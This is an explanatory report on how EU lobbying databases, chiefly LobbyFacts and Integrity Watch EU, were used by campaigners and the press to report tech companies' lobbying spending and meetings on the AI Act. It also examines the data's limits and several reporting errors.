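# How journalists and campaign groups used LobbyFacts and other EU lobbying data in covering the AI Act

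## Where the lobbying figures come from

LobbyFacts is a free online database of organisations that lobby the European Union. Two campaign groups run it: Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels research group critical of corporate lobbying, and LobbyControl, which campaigns for lobbying transparency in Germany. Journalists and campaigners used the database, and other tools that draw on the same official records, when they wrote about how Google, OpenAI and other technology companies tried to shape the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The sums of money in those stories come from forms that lobbyists fill in about themselves, and the counts of meetings come mostly from lists that EU officials put online.

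### The AI Act from 2021 to 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The act bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for others that it classes as high-risk. The national governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*. Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission then met in closed talks called trilogues and reached a deal on 9 December 2023. By then, Parliament and Council had added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind ChatGPT. Parliament approved the law in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2025 thirteen independent experts delivered a voluntary code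 of practice to help companies comply with the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. Parliament passed the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moves the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rest of the package, on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents, is still under negotiation. The member states did not agree their position on it until 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*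 (2026).

### The Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is the EU's public list of organisations that lobby its institutions. The Parliament, Council and Commission run it together under the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). Companies, trade associations, consultancies, law firms, trade unions, think tanks and charities can sign up if they set out to influence EU policy. Lobbying includes meetings, replies to consultations, publicity campaigns and commissioned research. In *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) counted 17,269 registered organisations on 27 April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47% of them and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 27%.

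The rules exempt some contacts that an outsider might call lobbying. A company does not have to register just because it answers an EU institution's direct request for facts or expertise, or because it has an unplanned encounter with an official. A corporate group should register only once, for all its subsidiaries, and it may list a subsidiary's address as its own. Kergueno points out that Google therefore appears in the register as an Irish organisation, which matters to anyone who sorts the data by country.

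The 2021 agreement has the words "mandatory transparency register" in its title, while the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* describe registration as voluntary. The agreement binds the three institutions that signed it, and lobbyists have no general duty to register. But the institutions require registration for certain kinds of access. An unregistered lobbyist cannot meet a commissioner, speak at a parliamentary committee hearing or, under the Register's current list of conditions, meet Commission management staff. Members of the European Parliament may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

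The register's penalties are light. If a complaint concerns inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it within 20 working days of hearing about the complaint, the case closes. The heaviest measure in the agreement is removal from the register, with a ban on returning for up to two years. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of slides for journalists, gives these weak sanctions and the lack of legal force as reasons why some lobbying in Brussels goes unregistered. In 2025, after the Commission and Parliament had tightened their conditions, 4,112 organisations joined the register, compared with only hundreds in most earlier years. Kergueno takes the jump as a sign that the older rules had caught only a small part of the lobbying. If so, the register covered less of the lobbying when the institutions were writing the AI Act than it does now, although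 the total does not show how many of the new registrants are interested in AI.

Each registrant names the laws it tries to influence, the associations it belongs to and the people who hold passes to Parliament's buildings. It estimates its lobbying staff in full-time equivalents. A company or trade association also declares a lobby budget, which is an estimate of what it spent on all its EU lobbying in its last closed financial year.

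These budgets come as ranges because registrants choose a bracket from a fixed grid instead of entering an exact sum. They could give little more than an estimate anyway, since much of the cost is the time of employees who also do other work. The brackets are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, €250,000 wide above €1 million, €500,000 wide above €3 million and €1 million wide above €7 million. The last bracket, €10 million or more, has no upper limit, so a company that doubled its spending from €11 million to €22 million would stay in the same bracket.

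A company's entry in the register gives a single range for its lobbying spending, even if it lists the AI Act alongside half a dozen other laws. Consultancies' entries are slightly more specific, because they must state their revenue from each client and the laws the work concerned, but one range still covers all the work for that client. The register therefore does not show a company's total spending on the AI Act. Clients also declare what they paid each consultancy, so the same contract can appear in two entries, and anyone adding up figures across the register may count it twice if they do not check for this.

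Since September 2021, campaigners have also been unable to use the register to compare the lobby budgets of commercial and non-commercial interests, as they once did. Before then, all registrants gave a lobby budget. Now organisations that do not represent commercial interests declare their whole annual budget and their main sources of funding instead. If a charity employs forty people, two of whom lobby in Brussels, its entry includes the cost of all forty and everything else the charity does, while a company with two Brussels lobbyists declares only what the lobbying costs. Comparing the two figures would make the charity look like a far bigger lobbyist than it is. LobbyFacts criticises the change for this reason and wants every registrant to state a yearly lobby spend. Trade unions, like companies, still declare their lobbying costs because they represent the interests of their members.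 Staff numbers remain comparable, at least in principle, because every registrant has to estimate them in the same way.

### How LobbyFacts works

The register's website shows what an organisation currently declares, and LobbyFacts adds its past declarations. LobbyFacts imports the register's published data file once a day and has kept these files since February 2012, so users can follow a company's declared budget and number of lobbyists from year to year. The team also corrects some of the data. Several hundred organisations have registered more than once under different numbers, and LobbyFacts is still working to join their entries.

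LobbyFacts also uses a second official source, the Commission's list of meetings with lobbyists, which begins in December 2014. It updates the meeting data once a week and matches each meeting to the register entry of the organisation concerned. A single page can show what a company says it spends and which senior officials it has met. Around the start of 2025, the Commission extended the disclosure requirement to more officials, so meeting counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

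LobbyFacts calculates its own revenue figures for consultancies because the official totals come in what its *Disclaimer* calls "ridiculously large bracketed thresholds", the top one being €1 million or more. It adds up the lower end of the range reported for each client. A firm with ten clients in the €100,000 to €199,999 bracket gets a total of €1 million, although its real revenue could be almost twice that. LobbyFacts warns that its totals are probably major underestimates. Because they are calculated the same way for every firm, they are safer for ranking firms than for stating what any of them earned.

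LobbyFacts shows no register data from 20 September 2021 to 12 May 2022 because of the switch to the new rules. Registrants had six months from 20 September to move their entries to the new format, and the daily files lacked financial data for some of them until 13 May 2022. The Commission had proposed the AI Act five months before the gap began, and Parliament and Council were both still working out their positions when it ended. Because a declaration covers a whole past year, a company's costs for 2021 could still appear in its entry after the gap, until the next yearly update replaced them. But LobbyFacts does not show how entries read, or how they changed, during the gap.

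LobbyFacts disclaims responsibility for errors in the official data, some of which it knows to be inaccurate or misleading, and advises users to confirm figures at the original sources. Current figures are quick to check on the register's website, but older ones are harder to confirm because the site no longer shows them. LobbyFacts describes its historical data as available nowhere else. According to the register's Guidelines, however, earlier declarations remain open to the public on data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. If so, the advantage of LobbyFacts is that it has made them searchable.

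### Integrity Watch EU

Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation, has run a comparable tool, Integrity Watch EU, since 2014. It began with data on politicians. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Researching corporate lobbying in the EU* lists Integrity Watch EU's sources as the financial interests declared by members of the European Parliament and the meetings published by members and the Commission.

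Two updates have made it more like LobbyFacts. In April 2025, the site moved to automatic daily updates for nearly all its tools and added meetings held by Commission managers below the top rank (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access?*). In May 2026, Transparency International EU added a section on lobbyists that uses Transparency Register data to show who lobbies on which subject and with what resources.

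Anyone interested in Parliament's part in the AI Act needs Integrity Watch EU, because LobbyFacts has no data on MEPs' meetings or outside income. But MEPs often enter the same organisation's name differently. Transparency International EU itself appears under several names, and only slightly more than half of MEPs use the official one. Software therefore cannot reliably match these meetings to the register, and a search for one spelling of a company's name may miss some of them. LobbyFacts, however, has the long series of old register entries and the recalculated totals for consultancies, which a reporter needs to show that a company's lobby budget has grown.

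The two sites can also give different numbers for what looks like the same thing. Integrity Watch EU counts by organisation, so a meeting that three companies attend counts three times. LobbyFacts warns that the Commission's list may include a meeting twice if a commissioner and a member of their staff both report it. A story that quotes a count of meetings should therefore name the tool and the search date, and use one tool for any comparison.

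The owners of both tools campaign for stricter lobbying rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl use LobbyFacts to demand a legally binding register with effective sanctions, and online publication of all the Commission's meetings with lobbyists, including those of junior officials. Transparency International EU pressed for the wider disclosure of Commission meetings and objects that members of Parliament may still meet unregistered lobbyists. This campaigning is a reason to examine what a campaign group has chosen to count and how it describes the number, but it gives little reason to distrust the copied figures, which anyone can check against an official source.

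### From a company's form to a news story

A hypothetical technology company's financial year ends in December. In the spring of 2023, an employee estimates what the company spent on EU lobbying on all subjects in 2022 and picks the bracket from €5.5 million to €5,999,999. The register publishes the entry, and LobbyFacts copies it within about a day. That autumn, with the AI Act in trilogues, a campaign group downloads the data, selects the technology companies and adds up their budgets. The group must choose the lower end, upper end or middle of each range, and over several dozen companies that choice can change the total by millions. A newspaper then reports the total in an article about the AI Act. That total includes spending on lobbying over many other laws, and the company had spent its share before Parliament adopted its position on the Act.

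Reporters can get the figures more directly by searching LobbyFacts themselves, and Corporate Europe Observatory encourages them to. In May 2025 it taught them how at Dataharvest, a conference for investigative journalists, where it also offered to run a limited number of custom searches and asked to hear about any resulting stories. The group co-owns the database and writes reports from it, so a newspaper that credits only "Corporate Europe Observatory" may well be using LobbyFacts data.

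## Declared spending and how the press reported it

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two owners of LobbyFacts, have added up the digital industry's declared lobby budgets three times. Their totals were €97 million a year in August 2021, €113 million in September 2023 and €151 million in October 2025. Euronews, Agence Europe, AFP and several trade sites reported these totals, often in stories that mention the AI Act.

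### The digital industry's total

The first count, in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The Lobby Network* (2021), covered 612 companies and associations that lobby on the EU's digital policy, the second 651 and the third 733. These organisations include telecoms firms such as Vodafone and Telefónica, chipmakers such as Intel and Qualcomm, and the trade association Digital Europe, as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

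Because the register gives budgets as ranges, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) uses the lower end of each range, except for the lowest (zero to €9,999), where it uses the midpoint. It explains this in its notes and calls the result conservative. The 2025 count followed the same rule, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a translated German news story.

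Declared spending grew by €38 million, or 33.6%, between 2023 and 2025, and the coverage concentrated on the biggest companies. In the Euronews story *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, Kroet reported that the ten largest spenders had increased their total from €40 million to €49 million. About three-quarters of the overall increase therefore came from outside the top ten.

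Some of the increase in declared spending came from a longer list of organisations, but how much is uncertain. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) gives 565 organisations for 2023, whereas the campaign groups had announced 651. If 651 is right, the number of organisations grew by 13% and the average budget by 19%. If 565 is right, the number grew by 30% and the average budget by 3%.

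A new registration does not always mean new lobbying. If a technology company had lobbied for years without registering, and signed up only when the EU institutions tightened their conditions for access, its registration would have raised the total immediately.

Each budget in the three totals covers all of an organisation's EU lobbying, so spending on the AI Act can't be separated out. The campaigners linked the money to whichever laws were under debate. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) linked it to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms. In 2023 the group's researcher Bram Vranken warned that tech lobbying could "fatally water down" the AI Act. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025), written for the news service Agence Europe, linked the €151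 million to all three laws and mentioned a campaign to pause the AI Act.

The declared budgets also cover earlier periods than the the press reports that cited them. An entry in the register in mid-2021 usually gave a company's costs for 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In September 2023 the latest closed year was normally 2022, and in October 2025 it was 2024. The series therefore has no total for 2023, when Parliament adopted its amendments and the trilogues took place.

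### Why the 2026 figure is lower

In June 2026 the same two groups put the tech industry's lobbying spending at €73 million, about half the figure they had announced eight months earlier. Spending had not halved; the new figure counts only the 23 tech companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. It comes from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which ranks the 173 companies and associations from all sectors that meet that threshold. It should be compared with the first league, from February 2025, for which Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) gives a Big Tech total of €67 million.

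For the 2026 league, the researchers used LobbyFacts to list every company and association above the threshold on 11 May 2026, then looked up what the same organisations had declared in 2025 and 2020. This method tends to exaggerate growth because it leaves out organisations that fell below the threshold, such as one that cut its budget from €1.5 million to €800,000, but includes those that rose above it. The overall increase of nearly 50% since 2020 may therefore be overstated.

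The 23 tech spenders raised their combined budgets by €26.74 million, or 57.8%, over the same period. Amazon, Apple and Meta account for €19 million of that increase. Amazon's budget rose by €7.25 million to €9 million, Apple's by €6 million to €8 million, and Meta's by €5.75 million to €10 million or more. That is the register's top bracket, so further increases by Meta will not show.

### Google's budget, and OpenAI's

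Google joined the register in March 2011, so its declarations cover a longer period than the industry totals do. In *Google*, an article for LobbyFacts, Cann (2017) used the site's archive to trace the company's lobbying budget from at least €600,000 for 2011 to at least €4.25 million for 2015. Cann calls this a 700% increase, but the declared ranges allow only about 500% to 650%, an easy mistake to make because the budget grew roughly sevenfold.

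Journalists were covering these filings years before the AI Act. The Register, a technology news site unconnected with the EU's register, reported in *Google officially doubles EU lobbying* (2015) that Google's budget for 2014 was €3.5 million to €4 million. The site thought the true cost was much higher because this figure left out money spent on ongoing disputes. *Tech Giants Are Snapping Up Brussels Lobbyists as the EU Gets Tough* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, put Google's next increase at roughly 15–20%, but Google declared its spending in ranges, so the increase could have been anywhere from 6% to 29%. Statista's *Companies spending the most on EU lobbying* ranks Google first for 2017, at nearly $7 million (roughly €6 million).

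Google was still the biggest spender in the 2021 study, at €5.75 million, according to *Big tech firms Google, Facebook and Microsoft are the biggest spenders* (Bateman, 2021). In December 2023, LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies* listed Google at €5.5 million, behind Meta, Apple and Microsoft. In October 2025, AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, reported €4.5 million for Google. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times analysis, gives the same figure.

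| Year covered, or date of the entry | Google's declared lobby budget | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| For 2011 | €600,000 to €700,000 | Cann |
| For 2012 | €1 million to €1.25 million | Cann |
| For 2014 | €3.5 million to €4 million | The Register |
| For 2015 | €4.25 million to €4.5 million | Cann |
| For 2017 | nearly $7 million | Statista |
| Entry of mid-2021 | €5.75 million | Bateman |
| Entry of December 2023 | €5.5 million | LobbyControl |
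| Reported in October 2025 | €4.5 million | AppleInsider |
| Reported in October 2026 | €4.5 million | Kitson |

The 2026 league also lists Google among the companies that added €1 million in the year to May 2026. If its budget was €4.5 million by then, it had fallen to about €3.5 million in spring 2025. So Google declared less after the EU adopted the AI Act than before the Commission proposed it, while the industry total rose by more than half. Google may still have lobbied harder on AI by moving staff and money from other subjects, which its entry would not show.

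OpenAI's spending cannot be compared with Google's in the same way. Stieffatre names OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI as recent arrivals in Brussels that have added to the industry's spending, but gives no budget for any of them. Kitson lists OpenAI among the American companies with the most Commission meetings, but does not say how much it spent.

The same spending figure can appear under different years in different sources. Although Transparency International EU has its own search tool, *The Über-Lobbyists* (Kergueno, 2017) took the spending figures for 24 Silicon Valley companies from LobbyFacts. It lists €3.5 million for Google under 2016 and €4.25 million under 2017, while Cann lists those amounts under 2014 and 2015. Both ways of dating the figures are defensible, since a note under Kergueno's table explains that he sorted them by the year in which he retrieved them.

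Kergueno also found that the companies' combined spending had risen by 278% since 2014. Fewer than half of the 24 companies had a figure for 2014, so the increase reflects both bigger budgets and first registrations. He gives the new total as €15.3 million in his text, but the figures in his table add up to €13.6 million.

### Errors in retelling

AppleInsider wrote that spending on digital lobbying had grown by 33.6%, from €131 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. A rise from €131 million would be only about 15%. The correct 2023 figure is €113 million, which gives the reported 33.6%. AppleInsider also reported that Apple had spent a record amount on lobbying in 2025, but its figure of €7 million matched what Apple had already declared for 2022.

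Other errors are as small and as easy to catch. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* dates the €97 million to 2001 instead of 2021. Techzine's *Big Tech boosts lobbies to European Union significantly* reports that a quarter of the 651 organisations spent less than €5,000. The data cannot show that, because the lowest bracket ran up to €9,999. The campaigners had counted every organisation in that bracket as spending €5,000.

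*American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025), published by the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie, first credits the analysis of the €151 million to Politico, then in the third paragraph to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The name of another outlet, Business AM, appears at the foot of the article, so the figure had apparently passed through both Politico and Business AM before TechCentral.ie published it.

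Press reports got dates wrong more often than sums. The headline of MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) ties the record to the first half of 2025, but the campaigners had counted meetings for that period, and the budgets were for whole earlier years. In June 2026 the news agency AFP wrote that businesses were "set to spend this year" at least €381.7 million, in a story Digital Journal ran as *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips* still used almost the same words in September.

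Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, reported for Agence Europe that large technology companies had spent €73 million in 2026, although the year was not yet half over. A member of the European Parliament made the same mistake in Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026). Eydlin (2026), in *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen*, a story for the German weekly Die Zeit, dated the spending to the previous year, which is closer but not correct for every organisation, since each updates its entry at a different time. The campaigners are partly to blame, because their appendix calls the budgets "historical" but their main text refers to "this 2026 lobby spend".

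Marinescu's headline is wrong in a different way, because it presents the full lobby budgets of 733 organisations as money that Big Tech had set aside to undermine digital laws. Those budgets also paid for lobbying by telecoms operators and small firms, on any EU subject and from any position. The campaign groups sometimes overstate their case too. Vranken said in 2023 that Big Tech's presence had "continued to grow exponentially", based on a 16.5% rise over two years.

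### Which stories name LobbyFacts

Few of these stories mention LobbyFacts. Tech.eu's *The impact of big tech* (2023) does, in a sentence taken almost unchanged from the campaigners' press release. Journalists more often credited the two campaign groups, sometimes alongside the Transparency Register. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), an AFP story about OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, cites only the groups for the €151 million figure.

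| Story | Figure | Sources it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Bateman, Euronews and Reuters, August 2021 | €97 million | Campaign groups and Transparency Register |
| Tech.eu, September 2023 | €113 million | Campaign groups, LobbyFacts and Transparency Register |
| Stieffatre, Agence Europe, October 2025 | €151 million | Campaign groups and Transparency Register |
| Kroet, Euronews, October 2025 | €151 million | Campaign groups and Transparency Register |
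| AppleInsider, on the October 2025 report | €151 million | Campaign groups |
| TechCentral.ie, October 2025 | €151 million | Politico, then campaign groups |
| TechCentral.ie, from AFP, April 2026 | €151 million | Campaign groups |
| *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say*, AFP, June 2026 | €73 million | Campaign groups and Transparency Register |
| Pisonero Hernández, Agence Europe, June 2026 | €73 million | Campaign groups |
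| Kitson, October 2026 | €4.5 million (Google) | Financial Times |

Crediting the register for the total is partly correct, because the companies' declarations are there, but it leaves out the campaigners' role. They decided which organisations belonged to the digital industry and which end of each declared range to use, and the resulting total does not appear on the register's website. They used LobbyFacts for the 2023 count and the 2026 league table, and very probably for the 2025 count.

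The Financial Times did its own analysis instead of relying on the campaign groups. It compared the register with lists of meetings from the Parliament and the Commission, according to *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), a story on the Swedish business site Realtid. The newspaper's figures for Apple's and Microsoft's lobbying budgets, €8 million and €7 million, match those in the June league. This is good evidence that both analyses copied the register entries correctly, but not that the companies estimated their costs correctly, since both analyses use the same declarations.

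LobbyFacts keeps a list of stories that feature its work, called *Latest Stories*. It includes a Euronews article of September 2023 on the €113 million, which credits the two campaign groups in its opening lines. It also includes a story by the Spanish outlet La Marea on the telecoms company Telefónica, which gives the company's budget as a range, €2 million to €2.25 million, as few of the AI Act stories do. Two Politico Europe articles on the list, from the winter of 2022–23, are about Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament, and her sister's past lobbying work. Many entries are reports by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves. LobbyFacts calls the list a selection and asks readers to send in more links, so it doesn't show how often the press used the site.

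### How far to trust the declarations

Companies that answered reporters did not dispute the sums. In 2021 Google and Huawei told Reuters that they submit their lobbying data to the register, and Microsoft said that it sought to be a "constructive and transparent partner" to policymakers. Facebook, Apple and Amazon did not immediately reply. In 2025 Kroet asked Meta, Microsoft and Apple for comment but published no reply from them. TechCentral.ie reported the industry's general defence that lobbying helps lawmakers understand a complicated business.

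After publishing their first league in 2025, the two campaign groups complained to the register's secretariat about entries that looked too low or too high. The secretariat investigated, and the resulting changes came to €47.745 million. Only €2.45 million of this was added to entries. Registrants reduced their declared budgets by €23.145 million, and entries worth another €22.15 million disappeared from the register. Nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending, including the food company Nestlé (by €850,000) and the fertiliser maker Yara (by €600,000).

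By value, about 95% of the corrections were downward. This does not fit well with the campaigners' emphasis on under-reporting, but it does not refute them. They had picked out suspicious entries, so the result is weak evidence about the average one. Excessive budgets are also easier to spot. For the 2026 league table, the researchers removed 16 of 189 entries as implausibly high. None of those organisations had a Brussels office or a pass to Parliament, and some had probably made a mistake when updating their forms. The notes to the 2023 press release describe no similar check on the industry-wide total, although one misplaced zero could add millions to it.

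It is harder for outsiders to prove that a declared figure is too low. The campaigners suspect the food company Danone of under-reporting. It declares €50,000 to €99,999 for a Brussels office, at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists and several association memberships, and the same range for the services of a single consultancy.

The large technology companies are closely watched, so an absurdly high entry is unlikely to go uncorrected for long. But they may not all calculate their figures in the same way. In LobbyControl's December 2023 figures, Microsoft declared €7 million and the equivalent of 5.8 full-time lobbyists, while Amazon declared €2.75 million and the equivalent of 11. That is about €1.2 million per lobbyist at Microsoft and €250,000 at Amazon. Microsoft may have spent far more on consultants and publicity, or the two companies may have estimated their costs differently. Amazon's budget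 then rose to €7 million by October 2025, the largest increase of any company in that count, and the register does not show how much of it was new lobbying.

Some direct evidence also points to gaps in these companies' entries, though in their declared affiliations rather than their spending. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Digital Lobby* (2020) found that Facebook had worked with several think tanks without disclosing it, and that Apple and Google had not fully revealed their affiliations. Amazon declared its link to one think tank, CERRE, only after LobbyControl complained to the register.

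## Counts of meetings and who got access

Each published meeting has a date, a subject and the name of the lobbyist. Campaigners could not separate out spending on AI, but they could pick out the meetings about AI and see who attended. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* did this in November 2023, during the trilogues on the AI Act. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, it counted 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had published 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry.

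### How "Byte by byte" sorted the meetings

The Parliament figures came from Parltrack, a project that collects data from Parliament's website, rather than from LobbyFacts. On 12 October 2023 Parltrack copied 51,846 published meetings, of which 12,924 had taken place that year. The researchers kept a meeting if its title, or a second field called "related", mentioned AI, artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. That left 277 meetings, about 2% of the year's total.

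The result depends on how MEPs describe their meetings. The search misses a meeting labelled "digital policy" even if it was entirely about ChatGPT, and includes one on AI in hospitals even if nobody mentioned the AI Act. Readers can try other search terms in Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe*, a separate dataset of MEPs' published meetings since 2019.

The researchers then used public information to put each lobbyist into one of five groups: academia, civil society, industry, public bodies or trade associations. They left the group blank if they found nothing. The headline figure for industry combines companies and trade associations. Corporate Europe Observatory describes this method only for the Parliament data and does not explain how it selected the 97 Commission meetings.

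Vranken publicised the group's results in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. He reported that industry had 66% of the meetings in Parliament and 86% of those at the Commission. In both institutions, industry had roughly seven meetings for every one that civil society had. The difference in industry's share comes almost entirely from meetings with other groups. Civil society had about a tenth of Parliament's meetings, and nearly a quarter were with academics, public bodies and lobbyists whom the researchers could not classify. The Commission had only one such meeting.

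Vranken also wrote that industry's share in Parliament had risen from 56% in 2019–22. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10% over the same period. Most of industry's gain therefore came from the combined share of academics, public bodies and unclassified lobbyists, which fell from 31% to about 23%.

Google had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their personal staff (cabinets), only two fewer than all civil society organisations combined. OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven meetings with MEPs. These counts do not show which company had better access, because they cover different institutions and the study gives neither OpenAI's total at the Commission nor Google's in Parliament. It does compare their meetings with MEPs in March 2023, the busiest month, when Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four of the 67.

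One trip can also produce several meetings. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day, according to Social Europe. If the Commission listed all three meetings under AI, they account for three of Google's ten.

### Who had to publish their meetings

For most of 2023, Parliament required only some of its members to publish their meetings. The old rule appears in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2023). The requirement covered committee chairs, the rapporteur who leads Parliament's work on a law, and the shadow rapporteurs who follow it for the other political groups. Other members were only told that they "should" publish theirs. They could meet companies such as OpenAI without listing the meetings, so the 277 meetings are a minimum.

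In September 2023, after a corruption scandal, Parliament voted 505 to 93, with 52 abstentions, to extend the rule. The European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* announced that all MEPs would publish their meetings with lobbyists. The change took effect on 1 November 2023, according to Wahl's *EP Reinforced its Anti-corruption Rules*, about three weeks after Parltrack had copied the data. It is a little unclear how binding the rule is, because Kergueno calls publication mandatory but a European Parliament summary of the reform still uses "should".

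By late April 2026, less than two years into the current term, MEPs had published 63,518 meetings, almost as many as the 64,151 in the whole of the previous term. Kergueno attributes the increase to the new rules.

The Commission's lists grew for the same reason. Until the end of 2024, only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, who head the departments, had to publish meetings. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to all managers down to heads of unit from 1 January 2025. Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* puts the original group at about 400 people and cites an MEP's estimate that the new rule would add 1,100 more.

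Transparency International EU counted 5,813 meetings in roughly the first four months of the new Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous term. The number of meetings grew by a factor of 2.7, but the number of officials who had to publish them nearly quadrupled, so the increase is not evidence that lobbying grew.

Cabinets had to publish their meetings both before and after the change, so cabinet-only figures are safer to compare. An analysis by the news outlet Table.media, quoted by LobbyControl, found that the share of cabinet meetings held with NGOs fell from 22% in Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission to 16% in her second. This is better evidence that NGOs lost access than any of the totals, although it covers all subjects, not only AI.

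### The counts from 2025

Of the 5,813 meetings in Transparency International EU's April 2025 analysis, 492 (about 8%) mentioned digital policy, including the AI Act and enforcement of the Digital Services Act. At least a third concerned climate policy. The Commission had stopped labelling meetings by topic the year before, so Kergueno warned that the true number of climate meetings could be much higher. The true number of digital policy meetings could presumably be much higher too.

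Euronews reported the analysis in Trindade Pereira's *Who has the Commission had meetings with*, which credited Transparency International EU and repeated the figure of 492. Of all the meetings, the article said, nearly 37% were with companies, almost 30% with trade and business associations and 16.21% with NGOs. Neither Trindade Pereira nor Kergueno breaks down the digital meetings alone, so the 16.21% cannot be taken as NGOs' share of meetings on AI.

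The story's opening line says that NGOs got only 16% of the meetings "following" efforts by the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) to stop them using EU grants to influence policy. The figures do not show that those efforts led to the low share. A year later, Kergueno found that the NGO share had stayed at 16% throughout the term.

The story also leaves out Kergueno's reminder that Integrity Watch EU counts by organisation, so the true number of meetings was probably below 5,813. The self-described categories also need care. Of the three meetings von der Leyen had published by then, the only one with a self-described NGO was with the World Economic Forum, best known for its annual gathering of billionaires in Davos.

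In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that five companies had held a total of 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs from January to June of that year. Marinescu and AppleInsider both reported the figures for each company.

| Company | Meetings with the Commission | Meetings with MEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 |
| Google | 35 | 47 |
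| Apple | 29 | 47 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 |
| Sum of the five | 170 | 240 |
| Total the campaigners gave | 146 | 232 |

The companies' Commission meetings add up to 170, which is 24 more than the campaigners' total of 146. Shared meetings could explain this. If Google and Apple met an official together, the meeting would appear once in the total and once under each company. The difference could come from as few as six shared meetings, if all five companies attended each one, or as many as 24, if only two did. Two to eight shared meetings would be enough to explain the difference in the MEP counts. AppleInsider wrote that Apple's lobbyists "took part in" 29 of the 146, which fits this explanation, but neither article confirms it. Integrity Watch EU's counting rule would give a Commission total of 170.

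News outlets also reported different frequencies for the meetings. Kroet quoted the campaigners as saying that Big Tech had more than one lobby meeting a day with Commission officials, while MLex quoted them as saying three a day. Both are right, because the Commission meetings average 1.17 per working day and adding the MEPs' meetings brings the figure to about three.

Artificial intelligence came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings, more than any other topic. The count includes only technology companies, so it does not show their share of all meetings on AI. It also cannot be compared with the count in "Byte by byte". Google's 35 meetings in 2025 covered every subject and included officials who did not have to publish their meetings in 2023, whereas its ten in 2023 were only about AI and only with commissioners and their cabinets.

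In September 2025 the Commission held five workshops, called "reality checks", to prepare the Digital Omnibus. Bertuzzi and Tar (2025) reported in *'Reality check' discussions for digital amendments arranged by EU Commission* that the workshops covered AI, cybersecurity, data, privacy and digital identity, and were intended for companies, trade groups and civil society. LobbyControl reported that the 138 attendees included 114 companies (83%) and nine civil society organisations (about 7%).

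These figures apparently came from an access-to-documents request, not a lobbying database. On 16 October 2025 Vranken asked the Commission's digital department which organisations had attended. The department extended its deadline to 27 November, eight days after the Omnibus was due. Vranken objected that the public needed to know before the proposal came out whom the Commission had consulted, and the department eventually sent him four attachments.

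The published totals do not show how many of the 114 companies attended the workshop on AI. They also leave 15 attendees unexplained, and it is unclear whether trade associations are counted among these or among the companies. There were other ways to comment besides the workshops. A presentation on the Omnibus published by the Council of the EU also lists three public consultations, a call for evidence and a panel of small businesses.

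### What the counts leave out

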